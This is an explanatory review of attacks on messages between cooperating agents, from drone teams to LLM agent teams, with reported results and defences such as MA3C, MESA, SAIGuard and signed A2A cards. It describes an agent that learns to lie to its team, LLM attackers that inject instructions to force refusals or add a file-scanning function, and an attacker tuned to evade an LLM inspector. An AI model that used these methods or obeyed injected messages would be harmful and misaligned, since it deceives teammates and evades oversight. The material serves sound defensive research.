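Suppose drone 7 rates flying north at 3.0, north-east at 2.9, east at 2.0 and south at 0.5. An untargeted attack might only make it fly north-east, which it rates 0.1 below north. With the maximum loss, the attacker aims for south, which the drone rates 2.5 below north but which may be harder to make it choose. With the weighted loss, south gets 69% of the weight, east 28% and north-east 3%.

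Standen and colleagues used five games. In one, three agents have to find and gather at a landmark. Two are versions of the hunting game described earlier, with and without diagonal moves. In the other two, cars choose between stopping and going to avoid collisions, with up to five cars at one junction or up to twenty at four junctions. The agents either share everything they observe or use Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), in which they learn to choose from four fixed messages. Testing each combination at three attack rates gives thirty scenarios.

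The comparison attacks altered random messages with the untargeted loss and used existing rules to decide when to strike. These are the rewards for teams that share observations, with attacks in about 75% of steps:

| Game | No attack | Most harmful new attack | Most harmful comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering at a landmark | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hunting, four directions | 42.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
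| Hunting, with diagonals | 35.6 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Traffic, one junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −16.6 |
| Traffic, four junctions | −28.2 | −190.4 | −261.1 |

Standen and colleagues report that the new attacks were the most effective in half of the thirty scenarios, where they improved on the comparison attacks by 42% on average. Choosing messages by score did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 scenarios.

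The choice of loss function sometimes mattered far more than the choice of message. In the large traffic game, with attacks in about half of the steps, the untargeted loss reduced the reward only from −28.2 to −31.0 with random messages and −31.7 with high-scoring ones. The maximum loss reduced it to −227.7, even with random messages. All these attacks had the same limits, so a tester who used only the untargeted loss would have missed a severe weakness.

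The share of successful attacks is also a poor measure of damage. In the small traffic game, one comparison attack changed the victim's action every time it struck, yet the reward never fell below −1.54, presumably because it struck when stopping or going made little difference. With the maximum loss, the attacker changed the action only 63% of the time at the highest attack rate, but the reward fell to −18.3.

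### Where the attack did not help

Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the landmark game with shared observations, none of the attacks lowered the reward at the lowest attack rate, and several raised it from 1.56 to about 2.0. Standen and colleagues conclude that they were wrong to assume that the agents were well trained and that any change of action would therefore be for the worse. An attack that pushes an agent towards the action it rates worst may do little harm if the agent's ratings are inaccurate.

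More frequent attacks did not always do more damage either. In the large traffic game, the maximum loss reduced the reward to −218.4 when the attacker struck in about half of the steps, but only to −177.6 when it struck in three quarters. An attacker allowed to strike in three quarters of the steps can also strike less often, so a fair estimate of the damage at any limit is the worst result found at or below that limit.

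Teams that used RIAL resisted the attacks much better. The new attacks had no significant effect in the four-direction hunting game, and in the large traffic game they reduced the reward only from −25.8 to −27.1, while a comparison attack reduced it to −32.8. The attacker in these experiments also had the unusual ability to send messages that were not among the four valid ones. Standen and colleagues suggest that the receiver could replace any such message with the nearest valid one. Valid messages such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a distance of 2 apart, so an attacker that can move a message by at most 1 cannot bring it closer to a different valid message than to the original, and the correction would undo practically all of its changes. The correction would not stop an attacker that could replace one valid message with another.

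### An agent that learns to mislead its team

All these attackers set out to harm the team, but an agent can also learn to mislead others merely because it benefits, as *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) shows. In that paper, a self-interested agent replaces one member of a trained team and learns while the others' policies stay fixed. The training method passes gradients through the other agents' networks, so the self-interested agent in effect has white-box access to them while it learns.

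In two of the tasks, six agents earn rewards for being the first to visit each cell of a map. In one version, only half of the map counts. In another task, sixteen agents have to reach their own destinations without occupying the same cell. The table shows average rewards per agent:

| | Whole map | Half of the map | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
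| Cooperative team, without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Others, when the selfish agent cannot send | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Others, when the selfish agent can send | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent that cannot send | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent that can send | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in every task. The other agents were worse off than a cooperative team that never communicated.

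The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct what an agent had seen from the message it sent. The cooperative agents' messages matched their observations, while the selfish agent's messages described things it had not seen. In a map where the selfish agent did not compete with the others for cells, being able to send messages made no difference to the rewards. A threat model that covers only saboteurs would therefore miss some agents with a reason to lie, such as rival companies' delivery drones competing for the same landing sites.

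When the other agents resumed training alongside the selfish agent, their average rewards recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1. The selfish agent did even worse than when it could not send messages. But the team had adapted to that one agent, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave to future work the case where both sides keep learning, so it is unknown whether the team would have resisted a new selfish agent.

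### Training against many attackers

Defences trained against one attacker often overfit to that attacker's behaviour. In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this with MA3C, a method that trains the team against a changing population of attackers.

Each attacker can change every message in the team by a limited amount. With ten drones, it would have to choose changes for ninety messages at once, which is hard to learn. MA3C therefore divides an attacker into ten parts, each altering the nine messages that one drone sends. The parts learn together to reduce the team's reward.

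The population is useful only if its attackers differ. MA3C compares attackers by their effects on the team. A network summarises how the team behaves under each attack, and the distance between two summaries measures how different the attackers are. If a new attacker differs enough from the most similar one in the population, it joins and the oldest member leaves. Otherwise, only the more harmful of the two stays. The team and the attackers take turns training.

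Yuan and colleagues then trained new attackers that the agents had not faced in training. A team of agents trained only on random noise did well against noise, but its success rate in one version of Hallway fell by 87 percentage points against these attackers. In a game where agents must gather at a piece of gold, performance fell by 7% with MA3C and by 21% with a version that did not require its attackers to differ from one another.

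The robustness therefore extended to unseen attackers, but these came from a similar training process and had the same limit. When the researchers let the new attackers make larger changes than those seen in training, every method performed worse, although MA3C kept the highest win rate in a *StarCraft* task. They also report quick adaptation to changes five or more times as large, but only after further training. These tests did not cover unlimited alteration, against which Yuan and colleagues consider robustness almost impossible.

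Ma and colleagues ran a harder test of transfer: they trained teams on deletions, using a method called DMAC, and tested them on altered messages. They noticed that some teams rely heavily on a few links. In one system, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to close the most important links while closing as few as possible, then retrains the team with those links closed. The agents learn to spread their communication more evenly.

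These are the win rates for that system, before and after the extra training:

| Task | No attack | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft* | 81.2 → 83.7 | 27.8 → 60.4 | 32.1 → 69.9 |
| Navigation | 87.4 → 89.5 | 30.1 → 62.7 | 37.7 → 70.1 |
| Traffic | 91.7 → 93.8 | 45.8 → 70.4 | 43.6 → 73.8 |
| Hunting | 88.6 → 90.7 | 37.9 → 66.3 | 39.1 → 74.4 |

Training with missing messages clearly helped against false ones, perhaps because an agent that doesn't depend on any single link is harder to mislead through one. The teams still lost more than 20 percentage points under the learned attack. The paper describes the retrained team as facing "the same attack" as before, so an attacker trained against the retrained team might do more damage.

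Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier training methods concentrated on attacks that lower the team's expected reward and neglected those that break up its coordination. They train the team against an attacker that uses a measure from information theory to disrupt the interaction between agents. They report better robustness than existing methods across various attacks, and better performance when agents are missing. But their attacker changes observations and actions rather than messages. The method may well help when an attacker deletes an agent's messages, since this resembles a missing agent, but that doesn't show whether it helps against a false report from drone 4.

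### What a sound test includes

A test has to show how well the team performs without an attack, since a defence that slows every search does harm even when nobody attacks. It should also include a team that ignores all messages, which Sun and colleagues used as a minimum. This team needs to be trained separately, because a drone that has learned to rely on messages may fly badly when they suddenly stop, which would make the minimum too easy to beat.

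The two reference scores show how much of the benefit of communication survives an attack:

share kept = (R_attack − R_ignore) / (R_clean − R_ignore).

R_attack is the defended team's reward under attack, R_ignore is the reward of the team that ignores messages, and R_clean is the reward of an undefended team without an attack. A share of 1 means nothing was lost, and a negative share means the team would earn more reward by ignoring messages. For the destination task in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, the share is about −2.0 when the selfish agent lies and 0.7 after the others retrain. These values are approximate because the reference teams had no selfish member.

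Tests should raise the limits on the attacker step by step until they exceed those covered by the defence's guarantee or its training. One score at the guaranteed limit does not show whether performance declines gradually beyond it or collapses at once. Real attackers will not stay within the limit, so anyone deciding how much safety margin to leave needs to know which happens.

A defence should also be tested against an attacker that knows about it and trains against it. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents could detect flipped bits with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. This would catch any single flip, but an attacker that knows about the check can easily avoid it by flipping two bits, which leaves the parity unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues' filter, described earlier, stopped nearly all the damage from attackers that ignored it, but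 very little of the damage from one that had trained against it.

### A threat model and test plan for the ten drones

Suppose the drones defend themselves with the Ablated Message Ensemble and vote over pairs of messages. Each drone sets its speed along two axes, so the vote is a median. Every drone has its own signing key and a list of its teammates. The threat model could read as follows:

| Question | Assumption |
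|---|---|
| Operations | Two compromised drones send false reports under their own names. A jammer deletes messages. Signatures, step numbers and the list of members rule out alterations in transit and additions. |
| Reach | In each step, an honest drone receives at most two false messages and loses at most one genuine message. |
| Size of change | A false report may give any position on the moor, and different drones may receive different lies. |
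| Knowledge | The attacker knows the drones' weights, the defence, all messages and the walker's position, but not the honest drones' keys. |
| Timing | The attacker may act at any step, but the same two drones stay compromised throughout the mission. |
| Aim | The attacker wants to delay the moment when an honest drone sees the walker. |
| What stays intact | The honest drones' cameras, clocks and keys are sound. The compromised drones fly as they normally would. |

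Drone 7 then receives at least eight messages, of which at most two are false. In the worst case, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean, which is just enough for the guarantee. With a third compromised drone, only 10 of 28 would be clean, and with a second deletion instead, only 10 of 21. The guarantee fails in both cases, even though most of the messages are still genuine.

The test plan has five steps:

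1. Train the defended team, an undefended team and a team that ignores messages, then fix their policies.
2. Fly 400 simulated missions with each team without an attack, using the same starting positions for all of them.
3. Attack the defended team with random reports, with matching reports of a walker in an unsearched area, with a gradient attack that uses the maximum loss, and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against this particular team. Train the learned attacker several times from different starting points and keep the most harmful version.
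4. Repeat the attacks with zero to four compromised drones and zero to three deletions per receiver, training new attackers for each combination.
5. Report the search times for every attack and every combination, including those outside the guarantee.

The results might look like this, with one deletion per receiver (all the numbers are invented):

| Compromised drones | Average search under random reports | Average search under the worst attack found |
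|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 2 | 25 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 3 | 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 4 | 28 minutes | 55 minutes |

Suppose the undefended team takes 20 minutes without an attack and the team that ignores messages takes 38. With two compromised drones, the defended team keeps (38 − 31) / (38 − 20), or 39%, of the time that communication saves. With three, it would do better to ignore its messages, though the column for random reports does not show this.

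An average can also hide a few disastrous missions, so the report should include how often the drones fail to find the walker within, say, an hour. If that never happens in 400 missions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence limit. This figure applies only to the attackers in the test. If the designers change the defence to counter the worst of them, they have to train new attackers against it before they can trust the new search times.

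## How do these assumptions change when the messages are in natural language?

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) usually send each other ordinary sentences. Suppose a customer-service team has one agent that knows the refund policy and a supervisor agent that makes the decision. The policy agent writes to the supervisor, "The customer is not entitled to a refund." An attacker can reverse the meaning by changing one letter, which gives "The customer is now entitled to a refund." Replacing every word can leave the meaning intact, as in "We owe this buyer no money back."

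A limit on the number of changed letters or words would therefore allow the harmful version and forbid the harmless one. An attacker also cannot shift a word by 0.1, so methods like CroMAC, which protect a decision against slight changes to every number, have no obvious counterpart for text.

Limits on how many messages the attacker can alter carry over better to natural language because they don't depend on the size of each change. An LLM agent could run the Ablated Message Ensemble on text, with the same test for a certified decision. But it would have to query its model 36 times to vote over every pair of nine messages. It would also have to choose from a fixed list, such as "approve" and "deny", to count the votes, because two honest answers in free text rarely match word for word.

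### Messages that give orders

A drone's policy network uses a report as evidence about where the walker is. A language model processes its instructions and its teammates' messages as one stretch of text, so a sentence in a message can also work as an instruction. A false message might tell the supervisor to skip checking the order database, disregard the policy agent, or forward something to everyone. The supervisor may then act differently even if what it infers about the customer has not changed.

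A threat model for such a team must therefore include what the receiver can do. A supervisor that can only answer "approve" or "deny" can at worst give a wrong answer, but if it can also issue payments and run programs, one message may cause it to do either.

The effect can also last longer. Yu and colleagues' agents keep no memory of messages, but LLM agents commonly reread earlier ones at each step, and some store notes for later tasks. OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, lists poisoned memory among the main risks for agents and reports that such poisoning has changed agents' behaviour long after the original interaction.

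### Intercepting the messages to one agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a channel attacker that controls no agent in the team. The attacker can read and manipulate the messages sent to one victim agent, but it cannot touch the other agents, the messages between them, or any tools and databases. It knows the team's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

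The attacker is itself an LLM. At each exchange it reads the messages it has intercepted, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and writes a new one suited to the victim's role. The victim then passes the result to its teammates in its own words.

In the terms used for the drones, every message to the victim can be false while every other message in the team arrives intact. The victim then has no honest majority. Its teammates may have one, but the victim, though honest, now sends them false messages.

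The researchers gave the attacker two kinds of goal. One was to make the team refuse to help. The other was to make it produce something specific. For multiple-choice questions, this meant moving the answer four letters along the alphabet, and for programming tasks it meant adding a function that scans the names of the user's files. All agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack achieved its goal, for teams built with a framework called AutoGen:

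| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer, biology questions | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Add the function, HumanEval programming tasks | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Refuse, biology questions | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refuse, HumanEval programming tasks | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

In the chain structure, each of three agents passes its work to the next. In the tree, pairs of agents discuss the task and report to a parent. In the complete structure, all three agents talk to one another. The random structure connects four agents differently for each task. Results for a second framework, Camel, were broadly similar, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which structure some of the Camel figures belong to.

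Discussion helped most when the manipulation was easy to notice. The other agents could challenge a changed answer, but they had little reason to object to an extra function, because it does not stop a program from working. The biology questions come from MMLU, where the options are A to D, but the attacker's answers were always E to H. A simple format check would have rejected them, although the team would still have lost its answer. The experiment does not show how often an attacker could replace one valid option with another.

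The attacker's success also depended on whose messages it intercepted. In the complete structure, it succeeded on 43.9% of the biology questions when it intercepted the second agent's messages, and on 95.3% when it intercepted those of the last agent to speak. The attacker's tone had a large effect too. With its least persuasive instructions, it succeeded on only 13.6% of these questions when the second agent was the victim. The claim in the paper's introduction that the attack succeeds more than 40% of the time "in all cases" therefore does not hold for all of the paper's experiments.

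He and colleagues also attacked two systems in which agents with different job titles write software together. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, between 75.7% and 100% of attacks succeeded. In ChatDev, no attacks succeeded when the victim was either of two executive agents, about half succeeded when it was the chief technology officer, and 60% to 69% succeeded when it was the programmer. ChatDev prescribes the goal and output of each phase, and the researchers think this restricted the attack. A strict format can evidently protect a conversation between language models, as it can protect numerical messages, but only in phases where the harmful output does not fit the format.

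### Similarity limits for a stealthy attacker

An agent that suddenly receives emphatic orders to refuse all questions might notice something is wrong. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore train an attacker called MAST to make less conspicuous changes over several rounds. MAST controls some of the links between agents and can watch the team for a long time. A separate LLM inspects every message and judges whether it fits the sender, concerns the task and contains anything malicious.

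Yan and colleagues set two minimum levels of similarity instead of a distance limit on the message. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and is 1 when the directions are the same.

- The attacker picks out the subject, predicate and object of the original message and compares each with its counterpart in the altered one. The average similarity must be at least 0.80.
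- The similarity between the two whole messages must be above 0.92.

For lists scaled to length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to an L2 distance of √(2 − 2s), so a minimum similarity of 0.92 allows a distance of up to 0.4. The attacker still has a distance limit, but it now applies to a model's estimate of the meaning, which can be wrong. Sentences with opposite meanings are not guaranteed to be far apart.

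The first limit applies to an average, so it also allows one large change. If the subject and predicate stay the same, the similarity of the objects can fall to 0.4. Changing "The policy excludes refunds" to "The policy excludes exchanges" replaces only the object, but a customer may then get a refund that the policy excludes.

Training starts with a search through possible sequences of small manipulations. Another model estimates how far each step moves the team towards the attacker's goal, and the attacker learns to prefer the better steps. It can also decide to leave the messages alone in a given round. The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the results on the coding and research tasks of MultiAgentBench, a test designed for teams of agents:

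| Version of the attacker | Attack success | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Without the limit on subject, predicate and object | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Without the limit on the whole message | 90.9% | 62.7% |
| Without training | 31.9% | 55.9% |

The limits made the attacker much harder to detect and barely reduced its success. On other tasks, they reduced its success by a few percentage points at most. Knowing that an attacker had to respect both limits would therefore give a designer little reason to feel safe, whereas a limit of 0.1 on every number in a drone's message can rule out many attacks.

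Across all tasks and structures, MAST succeeded in 72% to 95% of cases, with stealth between 68% and 83%. In the same tests, the stealth of He and colleagues' attacks was between 12% and 49%. The success rates are harder to compare because MAST chooses its own goal for each task and could choose an easy one.

If the stealth figures give the chance that an altered message passes inspection, and the inspector judges each message independently, an attacker with 75% stealth would get four altered messages past the inspector only 32% of the time. The paper also reports success and stealth separately, so its figures do not show how often an attack both succeeded and went unnoticed.

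### Choosing which channels to guard

Inspecting every message takes time and sometimes blocks genuine ones. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) suggest guarding only the channels (one-way links between two agents) where a false message would do the most harm. In their customer-service tests, the most vulnerable fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

MESA ranks the channels without any data from attacks. Six of the features it uses describe the network, such as whether messages could take another route. For the other two, the team does ordinary tasks with one channel closed, and then with that channel's messages replaced by uninformative filler. The drop in accuracy shows how much the team depends on the channel. MESA turns each feature into a rank between 0 and 1, where 1 means the greatest risk, and averages the eight ranks:

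score(e) = (1/8) Σ r_f(e),

where r_f(e) is the rank of channel e on feature f. When the researchers instead fitted the weights to the results of actual attacks, the ranking did not improve.

In a test of the ranking, an LLM rewrote the messages on one channel so that they stayed relevant but became false. An attack counted as successful if it made a team fail a task it had previously solved correctly. The top-ranked tenth of channels accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth. Ranking the channels by the attack results themselves would have raised the top tenth's share to 39.6%.

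These figures show only that MESA points to the right channels. To stop attacks, Li and colleagues added a detector that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message:

| Channels with a detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| The top fifth according to MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

MESA did nearly as well as putting a detector on every channel, but about two thirds of the attacks succeeded even with every channel covered. The weakness is in the detectors, so better placement cannot fix it. A receiver's other evidence helps little when only one agent knows the relevant fact, which is the same problem a drone has with a sole witness.

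In the customer-service team, where each agent had different information, the average success rate of attacks ranged from about 10% when all agents could talk to one another to 35% in a chain. In a debate where every agent had the same question, the rate reached only 7%.

An attacker can also use the ranking. In one test, the attacker altered messages on three channels and the defender guarded two. When the defender always guarded the two top-ranked channels, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time if the attacker knew only the ranking, but 58.3% if it also knew which channels were guarded. When the defender instead picked two of the top four at random before each run, the rates were 12.8% and 47.8%. The low figures are probably based on the assumption that a guard blocks every false message, which the detector's results do not support.

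### Predicting what a message will do

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead inspect every message before its receiver acts on it and try to predict its effect on the whole team:

1. SAIGuard turns each agent's role, memory and history into a list of numbers, and does the same with the incoming message.
2. A neural network spreads the message's influence along the links between agents. Each of its two layers stands for one round of conversation.
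3. Another network, which has learned only from conversations without an attack, tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the team. Its errors should be larger for states unlike those it learned from.
4. If an error exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message if it came from outside, or asks the sender to write it again if someone altered it on the way.

The threshold is the median error in honest conversations plus three times a measure of how much those errors normally vary.

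The tests used teams of eight agents and four kinds of attack. Three of these target an agent, through a malicious prompt, a tool or its memory, and the fourth alters messages between agents. XG-Guard, the best earlier defence on average, looks for suspicious agents and isolates them. Each cell gives the team's accuracy on its task first and the attack's success rate second:

| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
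|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 84.6% / 19.3% | 87.0% / 9.1% | 88.0% / 8.5% |
| Tool | 40.2% / 54.1% | 68.2% / 17.5% | 88.2% / 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 52.7% / 51.2% | 78.4% / 39.0% | 94.3% / 3.4% |
| Altered messages | 77.7% / 14.0% | 87.0% / 0.5% | 89.0% / 0.0% |

On exam questions, a team's answer counted as correct if at least half of its agents gave it.

SAIGuard stopped all the attacks on messages, but this was an easy test. The attack rarely succeeded even without a defence, and all six rival methods reduced its success rate to between 0.5% and 4.3%. The attack is based on one by He and colleagues that did far more damage in their own experiments, so the number of agents and the definition of success seem to matter a great deal. SAIGuard's clearest advantage was against poisoned memory.

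Shi and colleagues do not report testing SAIGuard against an attacker that trains against it. MAST would be a natural candidate for such a test, because it keeps a message's embedding close to the original and SAIGuard relies on embeddings. Asking an honest sender to rewrite a message helps only if the attacker does not also alter the new version.

### Honest agents that repeat a false claim

The majority argument requires more genuine messages than false ones, and it assumes that honest senders are usually right. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seven agents judge whether a receipt is genuine and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3.3% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so voting doesn't help. Even if only half of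 each agent's errors are common to all seven, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

An attacker who finds a receipt the model misjudges can therefore mislead all seven agents without altering a message. Li and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same model, so their results include the effect of shared errors but do not show how large it is.

False claims can also spread. Suppose the seven agents discuss a refund for several rounds, and in each round every agent sends its current view to the other six, which makes 42 messages per round. Before the first round, the attacker alters a message to agent 2, which now believes the customer has a right to the refund. The attacker does nothing more. Agents 3 and 4 know nothing about the case and believe the first report they get. Agent 5 needs three matching reports, and agents 1, 6 and 7 need four, a majority of the six that each receives.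 Agents that believe the claim never change their minds.

| Round | Agents that repeat the claim | False messages in total | False messages to each agent that does not yet believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 of 42 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 18 of 42 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 24 of 42 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | All seven | 42 of 42 | – |

By the third round, the agents that require a majority have one supporting the false claim. If agent 4 had also required four reports, only agents 2 and 3 would ever have believed the claim.

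All 42 messages in the fourth round come from honest agents and arrive as sent, so none would count as faulty in Santoro and Widmayer's pair notation. The attacker would also stay within a limit on altered messages per round, because it altered only one message in the whole conversation.

Experiments support the general pattern. In Shi and colleagues' tests with 20, 50 and 80 agents, attacks on undefended teams succeeded more often as the conversation went on. In a smaller test, they attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the agents' states, represented as lists of numbers, with those in a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the team's combined state changed by 52%. If the combined state is a sum or an average, it can change this much only if the agents' normal states nearly cancel each other out, so the 52% may reveal little about how much harm the attack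 did. Li and colleagues also cite research from 2026 on instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent and on single errors that grow into failures of the whole system.

More conversation between agents can make attacks less successful. In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, attacks were least successful when all agents could talk to one another, presumably because a receiver could compare a false message with others. Whether agents spread a false claim or correct it depends on how much they know independently and how readily they believe one another.

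A Byzantine agreement protocol would not solve this problem on its own. If all the honest agents start with the same false value, the protocol requires them to choose it. These protocols also require checking whether two values are equal, which is simple for "approve" and "deny" but not for two paragraphs of advice. A team could run the protocol on its final decision, after the discussion, but by then the seven agents in the example would already agree on the wrong answer.

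Tracking where each claim came from would help more. If every agent passed on the original source, agent 1 would see in round 3 that all four reports originated with agent 2. It could then count them as one report and ask agent 2 for the evidence.

### What current protocols and guidance require

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different developers work together. According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, which quotes version 1.0 of the specification, production systems must use HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use, and servers must authenticate every request. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients check that the server's certificate is valid.

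Before an agent contacts another, it reads that agent's card, a file that gives its address, abilities and login method. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework that supports A2A, warns that anyone who can replace a card can redirect requests to another computer or remove a login requirement. The protocol therefore lets agents sign their cards. According to a post by the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first arranges the card's contents by fixed rules for order and spacing. Otherwise, a harmless difference in layout would make the signature invalid.

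According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, however, signing an agent's card is optional, and clients should verify a signature when there is one. In AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. Unless a client requires a signature, an attacker could replace a signed card with an unsigned one.

The signature covers the card, but the messages that follow depend on HTTPS. HTTPS protects a message only between the two ends of one connection, so any agent or gateway that relays the message can change it. The receiver also gets no signed copy to show a third agent. Unlike the generals in Lamport and colleagues' problem, the members of a team cannot prove that an agent told two of them different things unless the team adds signatures to the messages themselves.

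OWASP's non-binding list of the ten main risks for agent systems, from December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* quotes the summary of ASI07, which warns that unauthenticated or unprotected messages allow spoofing. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends that both sides authenticate each other, sign their messages and include single-use numbers to expose replays, and that registries of signed cards be used. PointGuard AI sells products for this purpose, but the measures are standard.

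Properly configured HTTPS would stop the attackers described by He and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues from altering messages on the network. These attackers would have to break into an agent's computer or an intermediary instead. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run all their agents' code in one place, where messages do not cross a network. The success rates in both studies therefore measure what an attacker can do once it has access to the messages, not how easily it can gain that access.

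A valid signature on a card shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that it does not show that the agent is safe or reliable. Likewise, if the policy agent reads a forged document and concludes that the customer is "now entitled to a refund", its signature on that sentence will still be valid.

The supervisor may also be unable to check how the policy agent reached its conclusion. Under A2A, agents do not have to share their internal reasoning or plans, a principle that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution". This lets companies keep their methods private, but the supervisor has only the claim unless the policy agent attaches its evidence, such as a signed copy of the order record.

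A signature also doesn't show that the sender has the right to give an order. A2A lets each server decide what a caller may do. A supervisor that can pay refunds only for orders in the database, and only up to the purchase price, limits the damage from a false message even if nobody detects it.
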